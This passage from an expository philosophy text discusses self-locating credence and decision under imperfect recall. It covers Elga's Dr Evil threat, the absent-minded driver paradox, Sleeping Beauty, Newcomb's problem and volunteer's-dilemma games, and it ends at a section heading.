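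The verdict also doesn't depend on a credence of exactly one half. A reader who is 90 per cent sure that he is Dr Evil still has an expected loss of 10 if he holds out, so he should surrender if C is less than about 11. Anyone defending holding out whatever the value of C has to argue that the reader can be certain, or very nearly certain, that he isn't Dup.

### Whether the coin argument goes in a circle

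In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) argue that Elga's defence of his third claim assumes the principle he is trying to prove. They deny that a man who wakes in Coma has the same information about the coin as before. They say that he no longer knows that he is Al, and that who he is now depends on how the coin landed, so any opinion about who he is should affect his opinion about the coin.

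Let a be his credence that he is Al in the case where both men wake. If he then learns what the man in Coma knows, Bayes' theorem gives his new credence in heads:

- 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9(1 − a))

This comes to 10 per cent, as Elga says, only if a is 0.5. If a is 0.9, it comes to 50 per cent. So Al can't rely on the 10 per cent unless he already thinks he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Al. Someone who starts with a different credence can apply the formula without contradicting himself.

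Elga replied by email that the third claim could be a premise without a defence if people found it credible for reasons other than the principle itself. Azhar and colleagues agree that the argument would then not be circular, but they do not find the premise credible for any such reasons.

The thought about waking up relieved gives the premise some support of its own, though less than Elga needs. If the chance of heads were one in a million, a man who woke in Coma certain that he was Al would have to be certain that the coin had landed heads, which is very hard to believe. But if he started out only 90 per cent sure that he was Al, his credence in heads would rise to only about nine in a million. That is much easier to accept, and Elga can say little against it except that waking gives the man no information about the toss.

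Azhar and colleagues still think it is reasonable to divide one's credence equally when there is no reason to do otherwise, and they agree that Dr Evil should surrender if he fears torture more than he enjoys his schemes. They deny only that an argument like Elga's can show that he is rationally required to.

### Weatherson's objections

Brian Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, attacks both the principle and the argument for it. He mainly objects that Elga confuses risk with uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she doesn't know where the ball will land but has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. Under uncertainty, nobody has a basis for calculating any probability. John Maynard Keynes's example was the price of copper in twenty years' time. Weatherson thinks a reader's ignorance about whether he is Dup is more like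 ignorance about the price of copper.

He would represent that ignorance with a range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for being Dr Evil and the same range for being Dup. This treats the two possibilities alike, as symmetry seems to require, without committing him to a probability of one half for each.

Al's credence about the coin then becomes vague too. If his credence that he is Al ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula above gives the man in Coma a credence in heads ranging from about 3 to 31 per cent. Weatherson compares this to a case in which Mack rolls a fair die to choose which of six horses to back. His friend Jane knows nothing about the horses. When she hears that Mack has won, she learns that the number on the die is the number of the winning horse, and Weatherson thinks her credence about the die should become as vague as her credence about the race.

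Bradley (2010), in *Confirmation in a Branching World*, finds it odd that Al's credence about the coin should turn vague when he knows the chance and has as much information about the coin after waking as he had before. One could also describe Jane's case the other way round, with the die making her opinion about the horses more definite. Weatherson adds that the absence of a reason to change a credence isn't a reason to keep it. Bradley answers that Al does have a reason to keep his, because people should match their credences to known chances unless something overrides them. This answers Weatherson's point, but Azhar and colleagues would say that Al's new doubt about who he is overrides the known chance.

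Weatherson also points out that Al has new sensations and stray thoughts when he wakes, and that for all he knows they are more likely to occur in Al than in a duplicate. Bradley replies convincingly that the duplicate has the same sensations and thoughts.

Another objection is that two people whose experiences feel the same can have different evidence. On Timothy Williamson's view, a person's evidence is what he knows. If the man on the moon knows that he is on the moon, he has evidence that Dup lacks, and that evidence rules out his being Dup. Weatherson doesn't press this very hard, since Elga would reject Williamson's view. Bradley says that a person's credences should depend on how things seem to him, whatever we call evidence. Followers of Williamson won't accept that, but their theory doesn't help Dr Evil much. It implies that he should be confident he is on the moon if he is in fact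 there, but Dup will feel just as entitled to that confidence.

Weatherson's remaining objections are about the words "feel the same" and about infinity. In one, Dr Evil makes 999 duplicates of a student called Dakota and puts all thousand Dakotas in coloured cells. The colours run from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green, so gradually that nobody could tell any cell from the next. If a Dakota must give equal credence to being in either of any two neighbouring cells, she must give as much credence to being in the red cell as to being in the green one, even while looking at green walls. Weatherson himself suggests counting two situations as similar only if they are indistinguishable from exactly the same situations. The red and green cells then no longer count as similar, but Dr Evil's and Dup's situations still do.

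Cases with infinitely many duplicates are harder to deal with. If there are infinitely many numbered duplicates of a woman called Morgan, she must give each number the same credence. That credence has to be zero, although she is certain to have one of the numbers. This violates standard probability theory, under which her credences in the separate numbers should add up to her credence that she has some number.

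In another story, Dr Evil rolls a die and tortures Odysseus if it lands on six. Otherwise Dr Evil provisionally releases him, makes two duplicates of him and rolls once for both, and he keeps doubling the group until he rolls a six. Anyone facing a roll has a one in six chance of torture. Yet whenever the game ends, Dr Evil has tortured more than half of the men who took part: one out of one, two out of three, four out of seven, and so on. If Odysseus gives equal credence to being each of them, it seems he must assign torture a probability of more than one half. The problem arises even though the probability that the rolls never end is zero.

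Weatherson admits that these cases don't refute Elga. Someone who accepts the principle can say that Odysseus goes wrong in his second calculation, when he combines infinitely many possible endings. The statistician Bruno de Finetti had reasons unrelated to duplicates for rejecting the rule that Morgan breaks. Still, having to give up that rule is a serious drawback for a principle whose appeal is that it seems obvious. A defender could apply the principle only to people who are certain that they have finitely many counterparts. This restriction looks ad hoc, but the principle would still cover Dr Evil, who knows that the message has two readers.

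### Adlam's case that any division is allowed

Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that rationality doesn't require Dr Evil's credence that he is Dup to have any particular value, or even to fall within a particular range.

Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. A woman who wakes without an alarm and wonders what time it is has what Adlam calls superficially self-locating uncertainty. She woke at only one time, and her body determined when, so she can base her credences on how long people like her usually sleep. Dr Evil's uncertainty is pure, because both men he might be exist in the same world. There are facts about how the Force made Dup, but no process put this reader in one body or the other, so he has no such process to base his credences on.

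Ordinary principles of indifference also depend on how we divide the possibilities. We give each face of a die a probability of one sixth, rather than giving one half to "one" and one half to "not one", and we can justify this by looking at how dice are made and thrown. Adlam argues that when no process produces the outcome, nothing makes one possibility per person the right division.

David Builes defends equal credence by pointing out that none of the usual reasons for preferring one hypothesis, such as simplicity, can favour one duplicate over another. Adlam replies that having no such reasons is different from having reasons that balance. If no reason could ever bear on the question, perhaps any answer will do. Builes also argues that a reader who leans towards believing he is Dr Evil must accept that his duplicate leans the same way and is wrong. Adlam doesn't think this shows that either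 man is irrational, unless we already assume there is one rational credence.

Her objection to Coma differs from that of Azhar and colleagues. She accepts that the man who wakes should give heads a probability of 10 per cent, and that his uncertainty is superficial because only one man is awake and the coin decided which. But she denies that anything follows from this about the case where both men wake.

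That denial means Adlam has to say that a standard rule about learning breaks down when pure uncertainty turns into the superficial kind. Under the rule, a person who learns something should normally adopt the credence he already had on the supposition that it was true. In a version of the case that Elga mentions in a footnote, both men wake, and five minutes later the researchers use the coin to decide which of them to put into a coma. If Al is still awake after six minutes, he has learned exactly what the third claim describes, so the rule would normally determine his new credence.

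The most serious difficulty for Adlam is an argument she credits to Kelvin McQueen. She gives it for simulations, but it works for threats as well. Suppose a million and one people get identical messages. If the sender threatens none of them, each reader should be certain that he isn't under threat, and if the sender threatens just one, it seems that each should still be nearly certain he isn't. Adlam's view allows each reader to be nearly certain that he is the one threatened. She replies that certainty in the first case concerns an ordinary fact, that nobody with experiences like his is under threat, and that this fact is no longer true in the second. That explains why the two cases differ, but it is no easier to believe that one threat among a million and one people would leave a reader free to think whatever he liked about whether he was the target.

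### Whether he can decide without a privileged credence

Even if Adlam is right, Dr Evil still has ten minutes to decide, and waiting for more evidence won't help him, because Dup sees whatever he sees.

Adlam's *Questioning Self-Location* treats a credence of this kind as a measure of how much a person cares about each of the people he might be. It describes seven duplicates, each with hair dyed a different colour, who have to bet on their own hair colour before looking in a mirror. If they want to maximise their combined winnings, they should bet as though each colour were equally likely. If they learn that the red-haired duplicate will die too soon to enjoy her winnings, they may prefer to bet for the benefit of the other six, and they will then bet as if none of them could have red hair.

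Dr Evil could do something similar. Dup will decide whatever he decides, so he can choose what he wants them both to do. If both hold out, Dr Evil keeps his plan and the Force tortures Dup. If both surrender, Dr Evil loses his plan and nobody is hurt. A reader who gives Dup's suffering a weight of w and Dr Evil's plan a weight of 1 − w should surrender if 100w is greater than C(1 − w). This is the same calculation as before, with concern for Dup in place of the belief that he is Dup. If C is 40, a reader who gives Dup's suffering and the plan equal weight should surrender, and one who gives Dup's suffering no weight should hold out.

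That would let Dr Evil stick to his original plan of not caring about duplicates. But the bets differ importantly from the threat. A woman who ignores the red-haired duplicate when she places her bet may still worry that she herself has red hair and is about to die. Dr Evil would happily sacrifice Dup, but he is worried that he himself will be tortured, and deciding not to care about Dup doesn't address that worry.

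He can also get guidance without settling on one credence. If his credence in being Dup ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, as on Weatherson's view, and C is 20, the whole range is above the threshold of one sixth, so he should surrender. If C is 40, the threshold is two sevenths, which falls within the range, so the range doesn't settle what he should do. He could then compare the worst outcomes, a loss of 40 if he surrenders and 100 if he holds out, and surrender. This policy is cautious but not irrational, though it takes no account of how many duplicates there are. Surrendering would therefore be reasonable, but someone less cautious with the same information could reasonably hold out.

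### The race to make more brains

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it gives power to whoever can make the most duplicates. Dr Evil could have protected himself by filling his battlestation with brains in vats that had experiences matching his own and would be tortured if they surrendered. When the message came, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The Force could respond by making thousands of brains that would suffer for not surrendering, and Dr Evil could respond with millions of his own.

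Using the terms of the earlier table, if the Force has n duplicates and Dr Evil has m brains, a reader should surrender only if 100n is greater than C + 100m. When C is 40, the Force wins if it has at least one more duplicate than he has brains.

Weatherson notices that Elga's principle, as stated, leaves Dr Evil an easier way out. A centred world specifies everything, including the exact half-life of every element. If Dr Evil hears of a new element whose half-life could be any of infinitely many values, he may give each exact value a credence of zero, and so give zero to every centred world. These equal credences satisfy the principle even if he is sure that he is on the moon. Weatherson closes this loophole on Elga's behalf by applying the principle to broader descriptions, such as "I am Dup".

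The strangeness of having the Earth's fate depend on such a race is weak evidence against the principle. People also give in to hostage-takers when they correctly believe that there are hostages, and nobody concludes that they should have believed otherwise. Each new brain changes how many of the people in Dr Evil's state will suffer for holding out or for giving in. If he made himself immune to the threat by staying certain that he was Dr Evil, every duplicate would share his certainty and be wrong.

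The race also depends on the message's readers being able to surrender. The night before the message arrives, Dr Evil is sure who he is and doesn't care about duplicates, so he has good reason to rip out the controls that deactivate the battlestation. Any duplicate the Force made afterwards would remember ripping them out, and if the Force knew they were gone, it would have no reason to send the message.

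## The absent-minded driver and one instruction for two identical junctions

Dr Evil could protect his plan by ripping out the controls before the message arrived, while he was still sure who he was. The absent-minded driver also plans ahead. He never doubts who he is, but he won't know which junction he is at when he has to carry out his plan, and that seems to give him a reason to abandon it.

Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) describes a man in a bar planning his drive home along a highway with two junctions. If he leaves at the first, he ends up in a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. If he leaves at the second, he gets home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The junctions look alike, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember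 whether he has already passed the other. He can't leave himself notes.

He would like to tell himself "Leave at the second junction", but he couldn't follow that instruction because he wouldn't know when he had got there. Any instruction he can follow is addressed to "me, at whichever junction", a class of two decision points on one man's journey. Piccione and Rubinstein also mention an older reading by the mathematician John Isbell, in which the decision maker is an organisation whose agents act at different points. The organisation may have to keep its instructions simple, and so tell all its agents the same thing.

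### The best plan

If the driver has to do the same definite thing at every junction, he gets 0 by leaving and 1 by driving on. So he should plan to drive on and sleep at the motel.

He can do better if he takes a biased coin and tosses it at each junction. Let p be the probability that he drives on. There are three ways the trip can end:

- He leaves at the first junction, with probability 1 − p, and gets 0.
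- He drives on and then leaves, with probability p(1 − p), and gets 4.
- He drives on twice, with probability p², and gets 1.

On average the plan yields 4p(1 − p) + p², which is 4p − 3p². The slope is 4 − 6p, so the average peaks at p = 2/3, where the plan yields 4/3. A fair coin would yield 5/4.

He must toss the coin afresh at each junction. If he tossed it once in the bar and did the same thing at both junctions, he would get 0 or 1 and never reach home. Randomising helps because a single instruction can then lead him to do different things at two places he can't tell apart. Isbell proved that randomising beats definite plans only when someone may face the same decision twice on one journey without being able to tell the occasions apart.

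### Why he wants to change the plan

Suppose the driver has no coin, so he has planned to drive on. When he comes to a junction, he gives credence 1/2 to being at each of the two, since his plan takes him past both. Elga similarly thinks Dr Evil should divide his credence equally between being Dr Evil and being Dup. Leaving is then worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while driving on is worth 1, because he'll end up at the motel from either junction, so it looks as if he should leave.

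But he knew in the bar that he would reach a junction, and he still wants what he wanted then. It seems reasonable to keep to a plan unless one's information or preferences change. It also seems reasonable to do whatever has the highest expected value given one's current beliefs. Piccione and Rubinstein call the case a paradox because the driver cannot follow both principles.

The argument for leaving also undermines itself. If he accepts it at this junction, he would have accepted it at the first one and left there, so he must be at the first junction now, where he ought to drive on. But if he would drive on, he may be at either junction, and the argument for leaving applies again.

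Letting the driver randomize doesn't remove the conflict. Suppose he plans to drive on at each junction with probability p = 2/3. Over 300 trips, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second 200 times on average. Piccione and Rubinstein set his credence that he is at the first junction equal to the share of his arrivals that are at the first junction, which is 3/5 here and 1/(1 + p) in general.

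Now suppose that he can choose a new probability, q, for this junction and any later one. If he is at the first, that is worth 4q − 3q², as it was in the bar. If he is at the second, it is worth q + 4(1 − q), or 4 − 3q. His expected payoff is therefore

- 3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

This is highest when q is 1/3, where it equals 9/5. Keeping to 2/3 gives only 8/5, so he has an apparent reason to leave twice as often as he planned.

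The only plan he never has a reason to revise in this way is to leave with probability 5/9 and drive on with probability 4/9. Calculated from the bar, its expected payoff is about 1.19, which is less than he would get by tossing a fair coin.

### Holding the other junction fixed

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, answer that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and on the road, but these considerations don't conflict. They say he goes wrong when he picks a new q for both junctions. He knows that "whatever reasoning obtains at one must obtain also at the other", but at each junction he controls only what he does there, and changing that doesn't change his choice at the other.

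If the driver continues at the other junction with a fixed probability p, his credence that he is at the first junction is 1/(1 + p), and his credence that he is at the second is p/(1 + p).

1. If he leaves now, he gets 0 at the first junction and 4 at the second. Leaving is worth 4p/(1 + p).
2. If he drives on now from the first junction, he will leave at the second with probability 1 − p and get 4, or pass it with probability p and get 1. That is worth 4 − 3p.
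3. If he drives on now from the second junction, he gets 1.
4. Driving on is therefore worth (4 − 3p + p)/(1 + p), or (4 − 2p)/(1 + p).
5. The two choices are equally good when 4p = 4 − 2p, which is when p is 2/3.

| Probability of driving on at the other junction | Credence in being at the first | Leaving now | Driving on now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
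| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |

A driver has a reason to drive on if he thinks he leaves more often than the best plan says, and a reason to leave if he thinks he leaves less often. The only probability of driving on that gives him no reason to change is 2/3. The last row shows the driver without a coin, who planned to drive on and now prefers to leave.

The two calculations agree because the value of driving on minus the value of leaving is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p). The numerator is the slope of the plan's payoff, and the denominator is the average number of junctions per trip. So the driver has a reason to drive on more often exactly when a plan with a slightly higher p would have had a higher payoff.

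The driver values his trip more highly on the road, at 8/5, than he did in the bar, at 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, report an observation by Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern that he would refuse 4/3 to give up the trip once he had reached a junction, although he would have thought it a fair offer in the bar. Of nine typical trips under the best plan, three end in the disastrous area, two at home and four at the motel, for a total payoff of 12, or 4/3 per trip. Six of the trips reach the second junction, so the nine trips include fifteen junctions. If we credit each junction with the payoff of its trip, the total is 24, or 8/5 per junction. The average per junction is higher because the trips that go well contain more junctions.

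### Whether he can treat the other choice as settled

Piccione and Rubinstein reached much the same solution in their original article, helped by discussions with Aumann, but they don't accept that it is the only correct one. Aumann and his colleagues had said that only a "mysterious psychic process" would let the driver control another junction from this one. Piccione and Rubinstein ask what such process could convince him that a change of mind now is a one-off, when he will face identical circumstances later.

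This disagreement resembles a wider one in decision theory. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by its effects, so it holds fixed what the driver does at the other junction. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one would expect on learning that one had done it. If the driver learns that he is leaving, he can infer that he leaves at every junction he reaches. He must then be at the first, where leaving is worth 0, while driving on is worth 1. So a driver without a coin who reasons evidentially keeps to his plan, whereas under causal decision theory he has no stable choice.

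Aumann and his colleagues set aside the case without a coin as not particularly interesting. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that rationality is about choosing from whatever options one has, and that a driver may not have a coin. Their reply seems right, and the omission leaves a gap in the solution, since most people who follow instructions don't randomise.

Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, points out a difficulty that remains even when the driver has a coin. When p is 2/3, leaving and driving on are both worth 8/5, and so is every way of mixing them, so the driver at the junction has no reason to toss his special coin rather than simply leave. But if he has no reason to toss it here, he had none at the other junction, and it isn't clear how he can be certain that he tossed it there. The calculation shows only that he has no reason to depart from 2/3 if he is already following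 it. His reason to follow it has to come from the plan he made in the bar.

Itzhak Gilboa separates the two junctions completely in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* (1997). He argues that a properly described decision problem never puts two indistinguishable choices on the same path. He replaces the driver with two agents, either of whom may have to act first, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If they behave alike, they drive on with probability 2/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the agents could also settle on different roles, with one always leaving and the other always driving on. Half the time the one who drives on goes first and they get 4. Otherwise they get 0, so their average is 2. The driver can't achieve this because he can't give his two choices different roles.

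Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a driver who really can control a later junction. He has a program that calculates the rational probability and, at each junction, prompts him to accept or reject the result. If he types "N" to reject it, another program replaces the first for the rest of the trip and uses a different probability, say 1/3. If he believes that he accepted the result at any junction he has already passed, typing "N" is worth 9/5 and accepting is worth 8/5, as in the earlier calculation.

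However, if this argument persuades him, he would have typed "N" at the first junction, and the program would not have prompted him again at the second. He can then conclude that he is at the first junction, where accepting is worth 4/3 and typing "N" only 1. The program therefore shows that the driver's control over the other junction depends on the details of the story, but not that he should abandon the best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox as a whole also depends on those details.

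### Sleeping Beauty

All these calculations use a credence about which junction the driver is at, and philosophers disagree about how to work out such credences. The standard example is the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Conitzer (2015) discusses in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

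Halfers answer 1/2, because that was her credence on Sunday and she has learned nothing since, as she already knew she would wake at least once. Thirders answer 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. On his blog, Schwarz argues that the answer depends on whether there are rational requirements on how beliefs develop over time. He thinks halfing is the most plausible answer if there are, and that thirding follows if there aren't.

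The driver is in a similar position if he tosses a fair coin at each junction and leaves on heads. He reaches one junction if the first toss lands heads and two if it lands tails. A thirder weights each junction by the driver's chance of reaching it, which gives a credence of 2/3 to being at the first. A halfer gives each of the two possible trips a credence of 1/2, divides it equally among the junctions on that trip, and arrives at 3/4.

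Schwarz shows that the best choice for a driver who reasons evidentially depends on whether he counts junctions or trips. If the driver counts junctions and assumes that he has the same probability b of continuing at both, his expected payoff is (8b − 6b²)/(1 + b), which is highest when b is about 0.53, not 2/3. He is then maximising his average payoff per junction, although he gets paid once per trip. If he counts trips, the chance of each destination is the same as it was in the bar, so his expected payoff is 4b − 3b² and he keeps to 2/3. Schwarz concludes in this 2008 draft that there is no paradox for halfers.

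Aumann and his colleagues also find no paradox, and they count junctions. The best plan passes the test at the junction if the driver either counts junctions and holds his choice at the other junction fixed, or counts trips and lets both choices vary together. So supporting the best plan doesn't show that a credence is right, because the result also depends on the decision theory.

### Whether payoffs can settle the credence

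Many philosophers have tried to settle the Sleeping Beauty problem by giving Beauty a decision to make. If one of the two credences predictably loses her money, that seems to count against it. Piccione and Rubinstein, for example, describe a bet that pays $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. A halfer will accept it every time she wakes, which happens twice after tails, so she loses 45 cents on average.

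Conitzer warns against relying on such arguments in general. James Shaw had designed a game in which a thirder who follows causal decision theory gets $200, although she would average $250 by always pressing the other button, and he counted this against thirding. Conitzer replies with Three Awakenings, a game with no coin. Beauty wakes on three days, remembering nothing of the others, and presses Left or Right each time.

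| Number of times she presses Right | Payment |
|---|---|
| 0 | $200 |
| 1 | $300 |
| 2 | $0 |
| 3 | $100 |

Suppose she is sure that she presses the same button on both of the other days. If that button is Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300. If it is Right, pressing Right now raises her payment from $0 to $100. So she presses Right, and since she reasons like this every day, she gets $100 instead of the $200 she would get by always pressing Left. She loses money because her choices on different days fail to coordinate. Nobody disputes that she should give each day a credence of 1/3.

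Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. After heads, Beauty plays the same game, and after tails she gets $100 each time she presses Left. If she believes the true odds, she presses Right and averages $99. If she mistakenly reverses the odds, she presses Left and averages $201, so she earns more with the wrong credence than with the right one.

To avoid coordination problems, Conitzer considers what he calls additive games. In these, each choice adds its own amount to the total whatever Beauty does on other days, and no choice affects how often she wakes or what she knows later. He proves that a thirder who follows causal decision theory always gets the highest average payment in such games, and that a halfer sometimes doesn't.

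In his example, pressing Left pays 3 on an awakening after heads, and pressing Right pays 2 on each awakening after tails. A halfer values Left at 3/2 and Right at 1, so she presses Left. A thirder values Left at 1 and Right at 4/3, so she presses Right. Over the whole experiment, always pressing Left averages 3/2 and always pressing Right averages 2, since after tails she collects twice. The proof works because her average payment weights each awakening by the coin's chance of leading to it, and a thirder's credence uses the same weights. A halfer gives too little weight to the two awakenings after tails.

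A halfer could try evidential decision theory, on which she treats her choice as evidence of what she does on both days after tails. That fixes this example but not all of them. Conitzer describes a coin that is equally likely to land heads, tails or on its edge. We can picture Beauty waking in a red room after heads, a blue room after tails, and once in each after an edge. Left pays 3 after heads or tails, and Right pays 2 per awakening after an edge. Always pressing Left is the better policy because it averages 2, while always pressing Right averages 4/3. But in the red room, she gives heads and edge 1/2 each, and she treats pressing Right as evidence that she would also press it in the blue room. Right then seems to be worth 2 and Left only 3/2.

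*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) uses a more limited version of evidential reasoning that avoids the error. Beauty treats her choice in the red room as evidence only about awakenings she can't distinguish from this one, and she treats her choice in the blue room as fixed.

Conitzer thinks his theorem gives thirding some support but doesn't settle the matter. A determined halfer can say that once Beauty is awake, she should care about her payment given what she now believes, not about the average she could have expected on Sunday. To make her actions reveal only her beliefs, we could give her chocolate immediately after each choice and suppose she cares about nothing beyond the next few minutes. Conitzer suspects we would learn little from such an example that we couldn't learn by arguing about her credences directly.

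His theorem doesn't apply to the absent-minded driver, because the highway isn't an additive game. Both whether the driver reaches a second junction and the value of leaving there depend on what he does at the first.

### Choosing a rule and choosing an act

In the bar, the driver chooses a rule for what to do at every junction he might come to. At a junction, he can instead choose an act for the place he thinks he is in. To choose the rule, he needs to know only the probability of each way the trip could end. To choose the act, he also needs a self-locating credence and a view about what he does at the other junction.

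If the driver's credence is 1/(1 + p) and his other choice is held fixed, the best rule always passes the test of acts. Piccione and Rubinstein prove this for every problem of the driver's kind, not only for his payoffs. The result depends on the driver having the same uncertainty at every point he confuses. In *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, Board constructs an exception by dropping the requirement that the points divide into separate groups that the driver can't tell apart.

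A rule can also pass the test of acts without being the best rule. In Three Awakenings, a Beauty who always presses Right has no reason to change on any given day, because pressing Left once would reduce her payment from $100 to $0. Yet if she can randomise, she does best by pressing Right about 15 per cent of the time, a rule that pays an average of about $221 and also passes the test. Comparing the two rules shows that the second is far better, but someone who compares acts, taking her other choices as given, can't get from the first to the second, since all three choices would have to change together. As Aumann and his colleagues say of the driver, coordination has to happen at the planning stage.

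Choosing acts can still be useful. Tewolde and colleagues prove that finding the best rule in a large problem can be computationally intractable. One can instead look for a rule that passes the test of acts by making repeated small improvements, but this search can end at a poor rule.

For a thirder who follows causal decision theory, the two approaches agree completely in additive games, because there is nothing to coordinate. They also agree for someone who remembers everything he has known and done. Piccione and Rubinstein cite the standard result that such a person's plan is best exactly when he never has a reason to revise it.

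The best act and the best rule also agree, in a weaker sense, in some cases without memory loss. In Newcomb's problem, a chooser can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that he would take that box alone. The best rule is to take the closed box alone, but causal decision theory normally recommends taking both, since his choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider a chooser who thinks that the predictor works by running an exact copy of him. He can't tell whether he is himself or the copy, so he gives each a credence of 1/2. If he is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If he isn't, it costs him $1,000. On average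 he gains $499,500 by taking one box instead of two, so the best act is what the best rule requires.

Cooper and colleagues extend this approach to predictors and other agents who don't literally run copies of the chooser, provided their behaviour varies smoothly with the chooser's rule. They show that when this behaviour can jump suddenly, there are cases where no reasonable way of assigning self-locating credences makes causal decision theory always compatible with the best rule. So we can't always treat choosing a rule as choosing an act with the right beliefs about where one is.

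Another advantage of the rule is that the driver needs to do very little on the road. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, assume that players choose their strategies before the game and are committed to them. A driver committed in this way only has to recognise that he is at a junction, which he can hardly get wrong, and toss the coin. His belief that he is at a junction is his membership belief. He can give any credence, or none, to being at the first junction and still follow the instruction correctly. Even if he has forgotten his plan, he can work out 2/3 again at the roadside, since the calculation he did in the bar doesn't depend on where he is.

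He would still do much better if he could tell the junctions apart. Suppose he remembers in the bar that the first junction has a petrol station and the second does not. He can then tell himself to leave at the junction without a petrol station, and he will get home every time, for a payoff of 4 instead of 4/3. On the road he only needs to notice whether the junction he has reached has one.

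## Requests to everyone that each person leaves to the others

People who receive the same instruction often have a reason to leave it to one another, unlike the absent-minded driver, who bears all the burdens of his trip and gets all its benefits. Suppose the professor's department has ten members, and at eleven o'clock the secretary writes to them all, "The meeting room is locked. Would one of you fetch the key?" Every member knows that he is a member, what time it is and what the secretary wants, but all ten may still stay in their offices because each leaves the errand to the others.

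The reasoning that sent them to the meeting doesn't work here:

1. One of the members is to fetch the key.
2. I am a member.
3. So I am to fetch the key.

The third line doesn't follow from the other two. When the secretary asked all the members to assemble at noon, each could apply the request to himself once he knew he was a member. With this request, a member can correctly believe that he belongs to the addressed class without having anything in particular to do. He also can't work out which member she means, the way the muddy children worked out who was muddy, because she had nobody in particular in mind.

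### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models situations like this as a game. N people decide at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to help. If at least one helps, everybody gets a benefit b. Each helper loses c, which is smaller than b, and a second helper doesn't increase the benefit. If nobody helps, everybody gets 0.

A member who expects all his colleagues to stay should fetch the key, and one who expects somebody else to go should stay. An equilibrium is a set of choices that nobody could improve on by changing only his own. The game has N equilibria in which exactly one person helps, but Raub (2022) points out in *Conceptualizing ‘Cooperation’ and ‘Defection’ in the Volunteer’s Dilemma* that each member prefers the ones in which somebody else helps. If the members can't agree on one of these and all behave alike, the only equilibrium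 left is one in which each decides at random whether to help.

Let q be the probability that each person holds back.

1. Helping is worth b − c.
2. Someone who holds back gets b unless all N − 1 of the others hold back too, which has probability q^(N − 1). Holding back is therefore worth b(1 − q^(N − 1)).
3. People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, so c = b × q^(N − 1).
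4. It follows that q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)).
5. Nobody helps if all N people hold back. The probability of that is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

Suppose that holding the meeting is worth 10 to each member and fetching the key costs 1, so that c/b is 0.1.

| People asked | Chance that each holds back | Chance that nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 98% | 9.8% |

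As expected, each person does less in a larger group, but on this model the secretary is also more likely to get no help at all. A member is willing to take a chance on staying put only if there is a 10 per cent chance that all the others will stay too, whether he has one colleague or ninety-nine. If they all do, the meeting fails only if he stays as well, which he almost always does in a large department.

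Being in a group doesn't benefit the members either. Each gets 9 on average, the same as if he always fetched the key himself. If they drew lots and sent one person, each would average 9.9.

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty people

In the secretary's case, a second volunteer only wastes his time, but in a case Hofstadter imagines in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), a second volunteer means that nobody wins. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, telling each that he may send a telegram within 48 hours, at no cost to himself. If exactly one telegram arrives, its sender wins a billion dollars. Otherwise, nobody gets anything. The twenty don't know who the others are, mustn't try to contact them, and can't share the prize.

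They win nothing if all of them reply or if none of them does. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one chosen face comes up. Like the driver's coin, the die lets a single rule produce different choices. When everybody replies with probability p, the chance that a particular person is the only one to reply is p(1 − p)^19. Any of the twenty could be that person, so the chance that somebody wins is 20p(1 − p)^19. This is highest when p is 1/20, where it equals 0.95^19, or about 38 per cent. With p at 1/10 it is 27 per cent, and with p at 1/40 it is 31 per cent.

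Suppose the die tells one of them not to reply. He has no chance of winning if he obeys it. If the other nineteen have obeyed theirs, there is a 38 per cent chance that none has replied, so sending a telegram anyway is worth about $377 million to him on average. A reply can never leave him poorer, whatever the others do. But all twenty can see this, and if they all reply, none of them wins.

Hofstadter answers that someone who would ignore a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die. For people with weaker wills, he imagines a button that rolls the die and sends or withholds the telegram accordingly, with no way to intervene. The button removes the temptation to ignore a bad roll, but a participant still needs a reason to press it instead of sending his name without rolling.

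### Whether people who reason alike should choose as one

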